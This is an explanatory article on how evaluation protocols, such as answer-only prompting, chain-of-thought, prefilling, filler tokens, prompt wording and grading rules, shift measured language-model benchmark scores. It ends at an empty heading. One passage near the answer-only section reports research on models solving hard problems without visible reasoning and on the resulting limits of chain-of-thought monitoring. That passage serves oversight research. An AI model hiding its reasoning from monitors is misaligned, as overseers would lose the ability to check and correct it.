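# How single-shot prompting, multi-step reasoning, tool use and self-verification change measured language-model capability

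## What an evaluation protocol fixes and why it affects the score

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and continues it. Developers, buyers and regulators compare these models by their scores on tests, such as the share of mathematics problems they solve or software faults they repair. A score depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, which is everything the tester fixes about how the model is tested. The protocol covers the prompt (the text the model receives), the answer format, the steps and tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the limit on output length and the scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, uses the term in much the same way in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,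 a call for comments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran until March 2026, describes consistent testing practice as only starting to emerge.

### From tokens to a success rate

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic, its developer. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory.

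*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) separates the parts of the process that turns a prompt into an answer. The core of the model is a function that takes the list of tokens so far and returns a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A separate sampling procedure turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token. The program adds this token to the list and runs the function again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a limit the tester set.

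A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the picking. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. The leading token has a probability of 73% at a temperature (T) of 1, 62% at T = 2 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the leading token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so the score can vary too. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives figures for 14 models, each tested three times on the same benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

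A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading, and the usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the model gets right. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test problems in school mathematics, each with a number as its answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all of them with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum length of the response. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which is one problem out of 1,319, 51.55% with 256 tokens, and 93.18% with 1,024. The short limits cut off many responses before the answer appeared. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses reached the limit, compared with 0.2% at 1,024. Hardly anyone would choose a limit of 8 tokens for a mathematics test, but a limit of 256 could easily be left over as a default from an older test with short answers, and the resulting score would make the model look mediocre.

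### The score as a function of the protocol

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, put this dependence into a formula. Let m be a model, x a task, y its reference answer and π the protocol. The model produces a response r, which may vary from run to run, and a grading function h compares r with y and returns a number between 0 and 1. The expected grade is

cₘ(x, y; π) = E[ h(r, y) ], with r drawn from pₘ(r | x, π)

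where E is the average over all the responses that the model might give, weighted by their probability. The expected score on a benchmark is the mean of these grades over its tasks. If a model solves one problem in 90% of runs and another in 30%, its expected score on the two is 60%, although any single run can only yield 0, 50 or 100%.

The expression has no value until someone chooses π. "This model scores 93% on GSM8K" is therefore incomplete, as a boiling point is without a pressure. Song and colleagues draw the same conclusion about capability in general, and they regard a leaderboard that uses one fixed prompt as a narrow slice of what a model does. They prefer to average scores over a range of reasonable protocols, since changing only the general instructions varied their 13 models' scores with a standard deviation of 0.63 to 2.63 points. This average is more stable than a score from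 one protocol, but someone still has to decide which protocols are reasonable and how to weight them, and an average over prompts that all forbid tools doesn't measure how the model performs with tools.

The protocol also includes the grading function, although Song and colleagues write it as a separate symbol. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B responses to the GSM8K problems and graded it with three rules for locating the answer. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%, looking for a number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for typical phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The software that runs the model can also affect the score. Verma cites a 2026 study in which Pape and colleagues kept the model, prompts and hardware the same and found GSM8K scores up to 16.60 points apart across five such programs.

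### Five choices that separate the protocols

Evaluation protocols vary in many small details of their limits, graders and software, but five questions about larger differences are enough to tell the named protocols apart.

An evaluation protocol fixes whether the model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought by themselves. The protocol also fixes how many calls the model gets, where a call is one prompt and one response, and which tools it may use. In program-aided reasoning, for example, the model writes a program and an interpreter computes the answer.

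An evaluation protocol fixes what feedback the model receives after its first output, such as a search result, an error message or its own verdict on an earlier answer. In ReAct, the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. In self-verification, the model judges its own answer and may revise or reject it. The protocol also fixes how the tester arrives at one answer to grade. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. Tree of thoughts is a search in which the model proposes, scores and abandons partial solutions. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, involves no such selection, so it describes what a user would get only if the user can recognise a correct answer.

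| Protocol | Written steps | Calls | Tools | Feedback | How one answer emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only condition | No | One | None | None | The only answer |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes, on request or by training | One | None | None | The answer after the steps |
| Self-consistency | Yes | Several, independent | None | None | Most common final answer |
| Pass@k | Either | k, independent | None | None | Any correct attempt counts |
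| Tree of thoughts | Yes, in pieces | Many | None | The model's scores for partial solutions | Best branch of the search |
| Program-aided reasoning | Yes, as code | One | Interpreter | None | Output of the program |
| ReAct | Yes | Many, in sequence | Search, code and others | Tool results | The answer that ends the loop |
| Self-verification | Usually | Two or more | Optional | The model's own judgement | The accepted or revised answer |

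Researchers often combine these plain forms. The grid is mainly useful for checking comparisons. Every column changes between the answer-only condition and ReAct, so a higher score under ReAct could come from the tools, the written steps or the extra calls. A fair comparison also has to account for the budget, which matters in every row. Lambert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, when testers made the time limits three to five times longer.

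### Shots, examples and attempts

In this field, "shot" can refer to either worked examples or attempts. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Single-shot prompting means one prompt and one response, with no tools, feedback or retry. A prompt that shows five solved problems and then asks a sixth is few-shot, and it is also single-shot if the model responds once without tools. An agent that receives an instruction with no examples and then makes forty tool calls is zero-shot but not single-shot.

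The number of examples in the prompt can change the result of a comparison between models and people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled these sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

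Lambert traces how the usual practice moved from prompts with solved examples to tests of agents. Early testers worked with base models, which were trained only to continue text, so they put solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, by convention five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. For multiple-choice questions, they often compared the probabilities the model gave each option instead of having it generate text. Adding written steps to the examples then raised scores in mathematics. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, gradually made the examples unnecessary. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, still mixed zero-shot and few-shot tests in the summer of 2024, but zero-shot testing was general practice by early 2025. With reasoning models, long chains of thought became part of ordinary testing. The leading tests of 2026 give models whole pieces of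 professional work to do inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the program that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules.

### Performance and capability

Performance is how well a model's outputs meet the standard of a particular test. Capability, or competence, is what the model could do under suitable conditions, and nobody observes it directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes the two by noting that replacing easy tasks with hard ones lowers the test score but should not change an estimate of capability.

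A model can do badly on a test of something it is capable of because the test also requires another skill. Millière and Rathkopf take an example from Hu and Frank, who studied whether models are sensitive to English grammar. In one version of the test, the model had to say which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The other version compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, and models often did better on it. A model that fails the first version may still track agreement between subject and verb but have trouble answering a question about it.

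Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners consider a model able to do a task if there is some set of conditions under which it does the task reliably. On this view, reliable success under one protocol is enough to establish the ability, but failure under one protocol doesn't rule out success under another, including one that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

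Failure on a task is still some evidence that a model can't do it. Once skilled testers have tried long chains of thought, tools and many attempts without success, inability becomes the more likely explanation. Barnett and Thiergart reply that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the most out of a model, so the elicitation gap (the difference between a protocol's score and the best score known to be obtainable from the same model) can always turn out larger than anyone thought. They seem right that failure can't prove inability, but it can still be stronger or weaker evidence of it, and failure on one answer-only prompt is among the weakest.

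Successes also need careful interpretation. A completed task shows that the model can do that task under that protocol. Barnett and Thiergart hold that it conclusively establishes the capability, which is too strong if "capability" means anything broader. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. A model can also answer correctly by luck or because it memorized the answer. Song and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot search all the training text, so a correct answer to a published question may come from memory. A claim about a broader capability needs repeated success on tasks that are unlikely to have been in the training text.

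An evaluation protocol must also specify what is being scored. Lambert quotes an extreme case from the report on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In one environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) allows that a capacity may be absent in the model alone but arise in the system of model and scaffold. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat the scaffold as one of the test conditions, unless it is so complex that they would call the combination a new model. The choice between these conventions is largely a matter of convenience. Under either one, the 97.1% belongs to Opus 4.6 together with that scaffold, so a buyer who receives only the model has no reason to expect it.

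## Single-shot prompting and the answer-only condition

A single-shot test sends the model one prompt per task and grades the one response. Suppose the task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The tester inserts the question into a template, a fixed text with a gap for each new task. The template in *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an instruction to put the final answer in \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around text. A small program called a parser extracts the contents of the last box in the response, and a comparison rule checks them against the reference answer, 50. The rule may first remove commas and spaces, so that "1,000" matches "1000". The response scores 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

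### Why testers choose it and where it breaks

The procedure needs one call per task and no tools, so testers can run many tasks. Lei and colleagues collected 477,240 responses for their main comparison. Other teams can repeat a test that consists of a template, a list of questions and a temperature of zero, although a provider may change the model behind its interface in the meantime. Testers can also easily compare two models, or two versions of a prompt, by using the same questions for both. Comparing the results question by question removes most of the noise from differences in question difficulty.

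Most of the weak points are in the steps between the response and the grade. In 6.7% of those 477,240 responses, the answer text contained no box that the parser could read. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 18 such responses out of 28,435, while Google's Gemini-3-Flash had 3,798, or 13%. A grader that accepted only boxed answers would mark them all wrong, and the gap between the two models' scores would partly reflect formatting.

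A length limit can distort a comparison even when it looks generous. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. It scored 59.1% with its thinking mode on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 72.3% with thinking off and a limit of 1,024. The 4,096-token limit probably cut off many of the model's long chains of thought, as in Verma's GSM8K runs, while the 1,024-token limit cut off few of the short derivations it wrote with thinking off. Thinking itself probably didn't make the model worse at mathematics.

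Under the usual rule, a refusal scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 10, it scores 80% when refusals are counted in the denominator and 89% when they are excluded. Either figure is defensible, but a user who wants to know how much of the shortfall comes from wrong answers and how much from refusals also needs the number of refusals.

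### How much reasoning fits into one call

"Single-shot" means one response to one prompt, however much the model writes before it answers. On the rectangle problem, Qwen3-32B with thinking on produced a long chain of thought and then a solution. With thinking off, it wrote a short derivation in which it called the width w, solved 5w² = 125 to get w = 5, and multiplied 10 by 5. An immediate answer would be just "50". Some providers hide the chain of thought, so even when the user sees only "50", the model may have written thousands of tokens first.

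Letting a model reason before it answers can double its score. Ryan Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). In single-shot tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens.

The answer-only condition removes this ambiguity by requiring the model to answer without writing any steps. Testers impose it in three main ways: they turn off the model's thinking mode, tell the model not to explain, or write the beginning of the answer so that the model can only continue it. Lei and colleagues compared all three.

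### Thinking Inertia

The study tested six models: three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model answered yes/no questions (from the benchmarks BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and open-ended mathematics questions (GSM8K and MATH). The questions were the same in all six prompting modes.

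| Mode | Thinking mode | What the tester adds |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on | On | Nothing |
| Think-off | Off | Nothing |
| Step-by-step | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefix | Off | The opening words of the response, "The answer is \boxed{" |

Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal" rather than off, and the prefix mode covered only the Qwen models and DeepSeek.

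To check whether a model had skipped the steps, Lei and colleagues split each response into the final answer A and the visible text T before it. They then computed three measures over the N responses in each setting.

The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that consist of an answer and nothing else:

ETR = 100% × (number of responses with empty T and a readable answer) / N

This is a strict measure of compliance, since even "The correct answer is:" counts as a failure. Question–pre-answer relevance measures how closely T relates to the question. A separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if T is empty. A paraphrase of the question can score highly without containing any reasoning.

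The explicit inference rate is the share of responses in which T contains at least one step of actual reasoning, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option:

EIR = 100% × (number of responses with an inferential step in T) / N

GPT-5.5 made this judgement from the question and T alone, and was not told which model or mode had produced T. It counted short or mistaken steps but not bare assertions. Five people labelled a sample of 600 responses in the same way and agreed with GPT-5.5 on an average of 98.8% of them, so the measure seems to describe the visible text accurately. It can't detect computation that leaves no trace in the text, and Lei and colleagues don't use it for that.

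Turning thinking off removed the separate chain of thought, but the models often worked out the answer in the ordinary response instead. Explicit inference remained in 5% of yes/no responses, 46% of multiple-choice responses and 99.7% of open-ended responses (99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Adding the strict instruction reduced the three overall rates to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. Lei and colleagues call the persistence of explicit inference "thinking inertia".

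The mathematics questions differ from the yes/no questions in both subject and format, so the researchers also rewrote one set of numerical multiple-choice questions in the other two formats. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the questions in multiple-choice form, 62.5% when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and none when it had to produce the number itself. Format therefore affected how often the model gave a bare answer, even when the underlying problem was the same. Accuracy was 77.8%, 78.9% and 52.6% respectively, but the first two figures are not directly comparable because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and far fewer of the multiple-choice ones.

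### What the 15-point drop measures

On open-ended questions, moving from think-off to the strict instruction raised the mean empty-thinking rate from near zero to about 40% and lowered mean accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These averages exclude Gemini, whose thinking was never fully off. The results for individual models don't support treating the 15-point drop as the value of written steps. The table gives the share of answer-only responses under the strict instruction and the change in accuracy from think-off, in percentage points.

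| Model | GSM8K: answer-only | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: answer-only | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | +11.0 | 0.0% | +12.6 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept writing derivations despite the answer-only instruction and lost almost no accuracy. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 complied to varying degrees and lost about 25 points on average over the two benchmarks. The 15-point figure combines these groups, so it depends on how many models in the sample complied. GPT-5.4 gives the cleanest estimate because it complied almost every time. Without its short derivations, it scored 23 points lower on GSM8K and 29 lower on MATH.

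The same table shows how an answer-only test can mislead when nobody checks whether the models comply. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% on GSM8K and Qwen3-32B scored 44.4%. With thinking off but no strict instruction, the larger model led by 93.4% to 89.9%. A leaderboard based on the strict prompt would put the smaller model 46 points ahead, mainly because the larger one followed the instruction to give only the answer.

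Models that comply lose accuracy on the kinds of questions a person would also want to work out on paper. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU fell from 92.2% to 74.8% in high-school mathematics and from 93.1% to 73.5% in college physics, but did not change in philosophy or marketing. A model seems able to recall a fact without written steps, but it often needs them for a calculation because they give it more computation before it answers. Lei and colleagues report only modest changes for multiple-choice questions overall, but that average combines subjects with large losses and subjects with none.

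Gemini's gain of 11 to 13 points under the strict instruction is harder to interpret, because Gemini never gave a bare answer. Better formatting could account for some of the gain, since many of its responses lacked a readable box. Stricter wording also doesn't always suppress more reasoning. On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored 66.1% under the strict instruction but 36.9% under the soft one, apparently because it often reasoned despite being told not to, but kept its lead-in very short when told to do that.

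### Forcing the answer

A model may not follow an instruction, so a tester may instead write the opening of the response and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling reduced accuracy far more. For the Qwen models and DeepSeek, mean accuracy fell from 84% with thinking off to 75% on yes/no questions, from 78% to 60% on multiple-choice questions, and from 84% to 33% on open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues graded only the first boxed answer and ignored later corrections.

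Even then, the models reasoned in their responses. Asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B completed the sentence with "yes", compared the sizes, and corrected itself to "no". On a GSM8K problem, it wrote the whole calculation inside the box. Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to only 1% of the open-ended questions. It usually filled the box and then kept reasoning, too late to affect its grade, and its accuracy was 19%. In about a third of DeepSeek's responses (1,854), the first box was empty, unclosed or unreadable, so part of its drop in accuracy is due to formatting failures.

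Prefilling also requires access that some providers don't offer. When Lei and colleagues put the same opening words at the end of the user's message instead, the models behaved much as they had with no added instruction. An answer-only score is therefore hard to interpret without the compliance rate. The tester has to measure that rate by checking the responses, because neither the setting nor the prompt guarantees compliance.

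### Filler tokens

Even when a model answers immediately, the amount of computation behind the answer can vary, as Greenblatt's experiment shows. He gave each model ten solved examples and told it to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also prefilled the response with "Answer:"; for the others, he could only add the word to the user's message. In one condition, he added filler after the problem, a count from 1 to 300 that contained no information about the solution.

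Opus 4.5's score on the 907 competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with the filler. If filler made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in ten million. Counting to 30 gave 49.0%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers, as did repeating the problem five times, which gave 51.2%.

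A probable explanation is that the model computes at every token it reads, including the filler, and can use the results when it produces the answer. The tester writes the filler, so the model can't use it to record an intermediate result and read it back, as it can with a chain of thought. Greenblatt notes that even with filler, a model's fixed number of layers still limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out.

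A reader of the post objected that the prompt had changed in another way too. It told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and this might have signalled that a correct answer mattered. Models are sensitive to wording, so the announcement alone could have raised the score. Greenblatt replied with a control run on Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Filler, announced as extra space | 51.1% |
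| Filler, announced as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler without any announcement | 50.4% |
| Announcement without any filler | 45.8% |

The announcement alone moved the score by less than a point from the baseline of 45.2%, and the filler alone produced nearly the whole gain. This answers the objection for Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt didn't run the control on other models. The control also doesn't show what the model does with the extra tokens. Greenblatt first described the effect as basic "meta-cognition", meaning that the model decides what to work on at each token, but conceded in the discussion that the cause might be something less interesting. The gain may also come entirely from arithmetic, which many of the problems require.

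The effect also does not hold for every model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler or repetition. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53.2% to 68.3% when the problem appeared ten times, but fell to 31.8% when the filler was a count to 100. Adding filler to every test would therefore raise some models' scores and lower others.

Greenblatt had to build his own problem set because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of the questions from several well-known sources, including MATH, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. This pattern suggests that the model had memorized answers. A model can repeat a memorized answer without written steps, so the strict instruction could cause larger losses on unfamiliar problems than those Lei and colleagues measured.

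Scores from a well-enforced answer-only test indicate how much a model can work out where nobody can read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written steps. This length has doubled about half as fast as the figure for software agents that write out their reasoning, and Redwood attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Ability without written steps is still growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to better text prediction by the base model, which suggests that it will keep improving as developers scale up training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder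 to monitor*, that frontier models are solving more hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

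## Holding the prompt fixed

Most testers deal with the effects of wording by sending one prompt to every model. This prevents them from picking a flattering prompt after seeing the results. However, the same wording can affect two models differently, and a single-prompt test can't show whether it does.

### The parts of a score

Suppose a tester runs several models on one benchmark, using several prompts that ask for the same thing. The score of model m with prompt p is then a sum:

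S(m, p) = μ + aₘ + bₚ + gₘₚ + e

μ is the average over all models and prompts. The model effect aₘ is model m's average minus μ, and the prompt effect bₚ is how much prompt p raises or lowers scores in general. The model-by-prompt interaction gₘₚ is what model m gains or loses with prompt p beyond those two effects. The noise e comes from the choice of questions and from chance in the sampling of answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same idea to single responses, with extra terms for the question, the temperature and their interactions.

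When models A and B receive the same prompt, μ and bₚ cancel in the difference between their scores:

S(A, p) − S(B, p) = (a_A − a_B) + (g_Ap − g_Bp) + (e_A − e_B)

With shared questions, some of the noise cancels too, but the interaction stays. An invented example, with the noise left out, shows how much damage it can do:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
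| Model B | 58 | 62 | 66 | 62 |
| A minus B | +12 | −2 | −16 | −2 |

The overall mean is 61 and prompt 1 averages 64, so its prompt effect is +3. Model A's score of 70 is 61 − 1 + 3 + 7, and model B's 58 is 61 + 1 + 3 − 7. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the 61 and the shared +3, leaving B's general advantage of 2 points and an interaction of 14 points in A's favour, so A leads by 12. A tester who has only prompt 1 can't separate the general advantage from the interaction, and adding more questions would only measure the 12-point lead more precisely.

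The lead is real for a company that will only use prompt 1, but it is a biased measure of how the two models compare in general.

Prompt variance, the spread in a model's score across different wordings of a prompt, is only meaningful if the wordings ask for the same thing. Messing therefore requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, an answer-only prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt belong to different protocols, so the difference between their scores is not prompt variance.

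### Formats and paraphrases in older models

Early measurements showed that prompt formatting alone could change accuracy substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitalization, spacing, field separators and option numbering of prompts. They tested ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on open models such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median gap between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gaps exceeded 70. In one task, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

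Model and format also interacted strongly, so a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so ordinary significance tests would have supported opposite conclusions about which model was better.

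Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand, and kept about 240 per task for simple language exercises and 175 per task for harder reasoning problems. They collected about 6.5 million responses across 20 models and 39 tasks. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in requests for a word without a certain letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46. The effect of the wording depended almost entirely on the model, so no single shared wording would have been fair to both. Each instruction was tested on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, so some of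 the changes in rank among closely matched models must be due to chance, but chance can't explain changes of 28 and 46 points averaged over many pairs of prompts.

The range of scores across prompts can exaggerate how much the prompts differ, as a smaller study shows. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, wrote a benchmark in undergraduate thermodynamics and gave its 33 text-only questions to GPT-4o with 17 prompts, three times each. Mean accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Chance variation between runs gave each three-run mean an uncertainty of about 0.03. Seventeen equally good prompts would typically spread over about 0.10 from this noise alone, so the prompts did differ, but by less than the range of 0.18 suggests. The 0.03 also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions, and 33 questions is a small sample of thermodynamics.

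Some of these prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, some forbade it, and others added a persona or an emotional appeal, so the range reflects changes in the permitted steps as well as prompt variance. More elaborate prompts brought little benefit. Two minimal prompts did about as well as several structured ones, and a two-phase version that asked for an analysis and then separately for the answer did not significantly improve on a single prompt.

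### Spread that comes from the grading

Some prompts lead a model to put correct answers in a form that the parser misses, which makes the model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined how much of the reported sensitivity comes from this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and graded the responses both with the usual automatic rules and with a second language model that compared each one with the reference answer.

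On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual rule compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Under this rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means an identical order every time). On MATH, where the automatic rule already recognised equivalent expressions, results were almost equally stable under both grading methods, so a good parser can solve the problem without a language model as judge.

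The comparison on ARC-Challenge changed both the scoring rule and whether the model wrote a response, because the probability rule never lets it write one. Gemma-2's probabilities did shift with the template, but they were a poor guide to what the model would have answered. This finding also casts some doubt on the older results, because Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked options by probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the reference text on many of their tasks. Only rerunning the tests would show how much of the spread in those studies would remain with better grading.

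Messing provides a clear example of the same problem. Four prompts for MMLU gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off at the length limit. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A reader who saw only the 70% figure would conclude that the models were extremely sensitive to wording, when one prompt had left out the answer format.

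### Sensitivity in newer models

Prompt variance has probably shrunk too, at least for changes in the instructions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in fine-tuned models and when the prompt contained worked examples. Sclar and colleagues had found that large spreads persisted despite all three, but both results can hold because a spread can shrink and still be large. The standard deviations that Song and colleagues found, at most 2.63 points, are also far below the older figures. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which separates the sources of variance much as Messing does, attributes only a small share to the prompt, even when the interaction between prompt and model is included.

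The strongest contrary evidence comes from a Meta study, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). *Brittlebench* edited the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. In a check of sampled questions, 99.8% kept all the information needed. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

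| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and other word-level noise | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or newlines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typing errors lowered even strong models' scores by several points. Paraphrasing barely affected Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by nearly 6 points, although GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum and might have done better otherwise. These figures somewhat overstate the losses, because each condition ran only once and the table keeps the worst edit of each kind, which is partly a matter of chance. The differences between columns are too large for this to explain. Stray characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more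 than 20 points and GPT-5's by less than one, so a comparison using a single badly formatted prompt could misjudge the gap between them by about 20 points.

A single edit to the prompt changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, counting swaps between nearly tied models. Without worked examples, the correlation with the original ranking was still about 0.9 for edits involving spaces around punctuation or split words, but about 0.65 for those involving quotation marks or newlines.

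It is unclear whether written reasoning protects a model against noisy wording. In the same study, chain-of-thought reduced Opus 4.5's average loss from word-level noise only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to simulated typing errors with its thinking mode on than off, 14.7 points on average, but the test used only 100 questions per setting.

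Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half the variance in most open models' results to the edits, and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These figures are compatible with Messing's 2.7% because Brittlebench divides up the variance of individual right and wrong answers, while Messing divides up the uncertainty of an average over 200 questions. If a new wording makes a model fail ten questions it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the average stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Hua and colleagues found this pattern when people graded the responses. Only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on the hard science questions of GPQA only 52% did, although the overall scores barely moved.

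With a capable recent model and a sound grader, rewording the instructions usually shifts a benchmark average by a point or two. That can change which of two models ranks higher if they are one point apart, but it can be ignored if they are 15 points apart. Results from a single prompt are much less reliable for identifying which particular questions a model can solve than for estimating its average score.

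### Three institutes and one model

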